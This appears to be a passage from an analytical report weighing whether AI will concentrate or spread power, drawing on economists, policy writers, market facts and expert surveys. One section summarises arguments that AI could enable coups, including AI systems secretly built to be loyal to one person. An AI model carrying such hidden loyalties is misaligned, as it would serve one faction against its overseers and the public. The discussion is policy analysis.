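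Korinek and Vipra find that only some of the forces that concentrated platforms apply to AI models. Large developers have lower average costs, as large platforms did, and users tend to stay with the service they know. But unlike a Facebook user, a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when someone else joins, and user data is not the main source of improvement in the models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that user data can help the firm that is behind, if extra data is worth much less to a leader that already has plenty.

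They also identify a force that platforms lacked, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. A lab with a better model can use it to write code and finish its next model sooner, so its lead may keep growing.

The loop doesn't necessarily lengthen the lead in time, though. If two labs improve in the same way, each at a speed that depends only on how good its own model is, a lab that starts three months behind will reach each stage three months later, however fast progress becomes. Faster progress does widen the gap in capability. On Epoch AI's index, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points if models improve by 14 points a year, and 7 points at twice that speed. The lead grows in months only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same stage, perhaps because it has less compute. A follower can also be faster, because it can learn from the leader's published work or buy access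 to the leader's model.

If a shake-out had begun, developers should have been leaving and leads growing by 2026. Some developers did leave, and Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs helped push Inflection, Adept and Character.AI into their deals with larger companies in 2024. But nine developers were within a year of the best model in June 2026, and the average lag of open-weight models had grown only from about three months to four. Korinek and Vipra write that there would be little reason for concern if competition stayed as fierce as in 2024. Competition in models mostly has, although investors are still paying for part of it.

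The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes AI in *Artificial Power* (2025) as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Its argument doesn't require a monopoly in models. The largest technology companies own the clouds, the data and the products through which AI reaches people. New labs have to rent from them and often take their investment, so these companies gain whichever lab wins.

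If the institute's claim were wrong, successful labs should have become less dependent on the large cloud companies. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI now sells its models through Microsoft's competitors, but Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. The labs have become powerful but remain dependent. The institute's claim would be hard to refute if it counted every successful newcomer as "Big Tech". The narrower claim, that owners of infrastructure get paid whoever wins, is easier to check and has held up well.

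The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more concerned with who decides what AI is for. In *Power and Progress* (2023) they argue that higher productivity raises wages only when technology creates new tasks for workers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. The people who direct a technology decide whether it creates those tasks. In their account, a small group of technology leaders now directs AI and prefers to automate work, so most of the gains will go to that group and to the owners of capital. Their main historical example is the British textile industry, whose early factories made a few people rich but hardly raised workers' incomes for almost a century.

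This argument holds even if AI turns out to be fairly weak. Korinek and Vipra cite Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that generative AI will add only 0.07 percent a year to growth over a decade, and remark that if he is right, concentration in AI will be a footnote in economic history. Acemoglu could reply that a technology can displace workers without making an economy much richer. There is little evidence either way so far, since most executives say AI has not changed employment at their firms.

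### If AI replaces the people that rulers need

Two works from 2025 explain why concentration might become permanent. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that anyone who seizes power today needs the help of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders and often have. If AI could do their work, a leader would need far fewer people to agree. The danger grows if the AI systems are loyal to one person, if someone has secretly built such loyalty into them, or if a small group has exclusive access to the strongest ones.

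Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* applies a similar idea to money. Some oil-funded states neglect their citizens because the state's income doesn't depend on them. Drago and Laine expect the same from governments and companies whose income comes from AI. Suppose spending $10 on schools eventually brings a government $12 of extra wage tax. If AI did most of the work and wage taxes fell to a quarter of their former size, the same spending would bring in only $3.

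Governments also pay for schools because voters want them. Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, still spends heavily on its people. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can prevent the curse. They propose strengthening democracy and spreading AI widely, which the diffusion camp also wants.

Neither argument predicts much that would be visible by 2026, because both concern systems that can replace most people. Small examples of the mechanism do exist. Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers the following year. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the kind of refusal Davidson and colleagues worry about losing, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company. But the Pentagon gave itself months to stop using Claude, so the government still depended on a supplier that could refuse.

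### Why AI might spread power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organisations to use those products well. They argue that the last stage takes the longest, because firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Even a large jump in what a model can do would therefore change the economy gradually, giving competitors and governments time to respond.

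They also deny that a more capable system is automatically more powerful. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish treats this point as central to the disagreement. A system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do, and laws and institutions can limit both.

AI companies could still be large and unequal. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that winner-take-all markets and monopolies are normal for new technologies, as with Standard Oil and AT&T, and that governments have to intervene. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan tells policymakers to "worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". The diffusion camp's best-known authors therefore expect some concentration and think ordinary politics can deal with it.

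Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about the concentration that safety measures could cause. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent because the methods are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license models and restrict downloads, then do the same for each new technology, and its powers would keep growing. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets.

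ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet scanners looks like the kind of physical bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan say AI lacks. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention, but doubt that the controls do much to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. The evidence so far supports this doubt, since China's best model was only about seven months behind despite its much smaller share of AI compute.

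The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a country gains power more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the industry that makes it. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine-made production further and became the largest industrial power. Japan led in parts of electronics in the 1980s, but American firms made wider use of computers.

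If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in models matters less than the skills of ordinary engineers and managers. The United States' rank of 21st in AI use would then be a worse sign for it than losing first place on a benchmark. But his theory doesn't predict that power will spread among countries, because a country that used AI much more widely than its rivals could come to dominate them.

Other authors expect diffusion among workers and developers. The economist David Autor argued in 2024 that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting people with some training do work now reserved for highly paid experts, much as nurse practitioners took over some of doctors' work. Mark Zuckerberg argued the same year that open-weight models would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies.

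The trial in which ChatGPT narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers supports Autor's argument. But when people choose for themselves how to use AI, conversations about work in the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those about work in the worst-paid third. Zuckerberg's argument was sound as long as companies kept giving away strong models, but Meta kept its next leading model closed.

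### Four facts that both camps cite

*The leading model changes often.* No company has kept the lead on Epoch AI's index for long since early 2024, which supports the diffusion camp. But only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led in that time, which suggests that the top is not open to newcomers. The market doesn't appear to be tipping towards one company either, since leads would then have grown longer, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI reached third place on another ranking within 17 months of its founding. They conclude that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough, but few can afford to.

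*ChatGPT has more than a billion users.* No earlier software gave so many people so much expert-like help, and many of them pay nothing. One company can also change what a billion people see by adjusting one model. OpenAI's power over those users depends on whether they would leave if the service got worse. ChatGPT kept growing after OpenAI began showing ads to free users in 2026, so the ads evidently didn't drive most people away, although ChatGPT might have grown faster without them. People can leave, but most use only one chatbot and few seem to compare it with others.

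*China has nearly caught up with the United States.* The diffusion camp takes this as evidence that even a government determined to keep a technology from a rival can delay the rival only briefly. The centralization camp points out that two countries have nearly all the strong models and everyone else must choose between them. A ministry in Brazil or Kenya gains from having a second supplier because it can threaten to switch, but it still can't build its own model. If the ability to build leading models were spreading as quickly as the ability to use them, a third country should have had a developer within a year of the best by June 2026, but none did.

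*A few companies control the chips.* This is the centralization camp's best evidence. The diffusion camp replies that this control has not had the expected effects, since the number of developers near the frontier grew and prices fell while Nvidia, TSMC and ASML kept their positions. Akimitsu adds a reason why control of the minerals could weaken. Among minerals with reported reserves, the reserves are the least concentrated by country and refining is the most. Refining became concentrated because some countries built refineries, so others could reduce the concentration by building their own. But that takes years, and by 2026 high profits had led Google and Amazon to introduce new accelerators but had not led to a second maker of extreme-ultraviolet scanners.

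### Concentrated inputs, widespread use

Many economists combine the two views and hold that AI is concentrated in its inputs but widely used. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, expects developers to benefit from economies of scale, but also expects AI to resemble electricity, whose greatest benefits came in the industries that used it. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the expected productivity gains assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools, and that access depends largely on whether new firms can enter and customers can switch easily.

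The comparison with electricity leaves out regulation. Many power companies were local monopolies, but regulators set their prices and required them to serve everyone. AI developers have no general duty of that kind. Korinek and Vipra suggest rules against discriminating between customers and note that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which gave them an advantage over their competitors.

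The middle position describes market shares accurately, but it is reassuring only if the owners of inputs can't or won't use them against the people who depend on them. Governments already did this when the United States cut China off from advanced chips in 2022 and when China stopped selling gallium to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish this use of a chokepoint from a "panopticon" effect, in which a state learns from what passes through networks it controls. Cloud services and chatbots could let a state both cut off users and learn from what they send.

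Companies have also cut off customers. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding software company. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. That September, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Many people who fear the power of cloud companies would approve of Microsoft's decision, even though it relied on that power.

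A cut-off does more harm when customers have fewer alternatives. When OpenAI blocked software requests from China in July 2024, its customers could switch to Chinese developers, who offered them discounts. China has had no comparable replacement for ASML's scanners. This supports Akimitsu's view that the danger lies with the suppliers of inputs, but control of models could become as dangerous as control of inputs if there were fewer good substitutes.

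Input owners' power has mostly affected ordinary users through prices. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia made about 75 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales. At that margin, a chip that costs $25 to make would sell for $100. At a 50 percent margin, it would sell for $50. If chips made up half of a developer's computing costs, the lower margin would cut those costs by a quarter. Part of Nvidia's margin pays for research and rewards better design, so not all of it is an overcharge. Korinek and Vipra also cite reports that the US Justice Department was concerned in 2024 about how Nvidia allocated its chips among customers, but that concern does not show that Nvidia punished anyone.

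There is no well-documented case of a company using its control of chips or cloud computing to raise prices sharply for the general public or shut out large numbers of people. That is moderately good news but weak evidence about the future, because a supplier with no competitors can get much of what it wants without carrying out a threat.

### The dispute over extrapolation

All of this evidence comes from a period in which people did most of the work of improving AI. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that period is about to end. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that in the next 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make arguments from past technologies irrelevant. If so, seven-week leads and falling prices are weak evidence of what comes next.

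Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside the laboratory to slow any such loop, because a system has to learn from real use and people have to build products and trust them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*, partly because it is difficult to understand one worldview while committed to another.

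The two groups nevertheless published a joint statement in *Asterisk* in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI, if developed and deployed within a decade, would not be normal at all. Both groups thought it generally good for AI to spread through the economy, and dangerous for it to improve very rapidly in secret inside one company.

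The two camps expect similar things in the next few years, so the record to 2026 is only weak evidence for one view over the other. Suppose someone thinks the two views equally likely, and gives the slow economic effects seen so far an 80 percent chance under one and a 70 percent chance under the other. Those effects should raise their confidence in the first view only from 50 to 53 percent. Higher test scores don't help much either, because both camps thought AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029.

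Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the decade, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. A comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents now do long tasks with little help, but they don't clearly meet that condition, because programming is only one kind of work and is unusually easy to check.

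When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were 2031. By November their dates were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. They attributed the change to events since publication and a better forecasting model. The delays of two to four years are a real concession, but all three dates still fall within ten years, so their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor remains.

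### What surveyed experts expect

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, participants estimated how likely each risk in their own field was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030.

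| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance with practical safeguards | Experts naming it among their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 23.5% |

The two rows describe nearly opposite dangers, since AI weapons become more dangerous as more people get strong models, and power centralization becomes more dangerous as fewer people do. The gap between 21 and 18 percent is well within the study's uncertainty. Katja Grace and colleagues found the same balance in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Seventy-three percent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help dangerous groups make powerful tools, and 73 percent that authoritarian rulers would use it to control their people. Many experts evidently worry about both, so they don't divide neatly into the two camps.

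The 18 percent figure needs care, because the study offers better evidence of how experts rank the dangers than of how likely any of them is. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. These outcomes differ greatly in severity, since $100 billion is about 0.1 percent of the world's annual output. The category also combined power centralization with an unfair distribution of benefits, so some experts may have been thinking of inequality and others of dictatorship. The participants were not a random sample either, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may worry more than their colleagues.

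Participants also gave most of the responsibility for dealing with these risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments. They gave comparatively little to the companies that supply computing power, and rated those companies among the least vulnerable.
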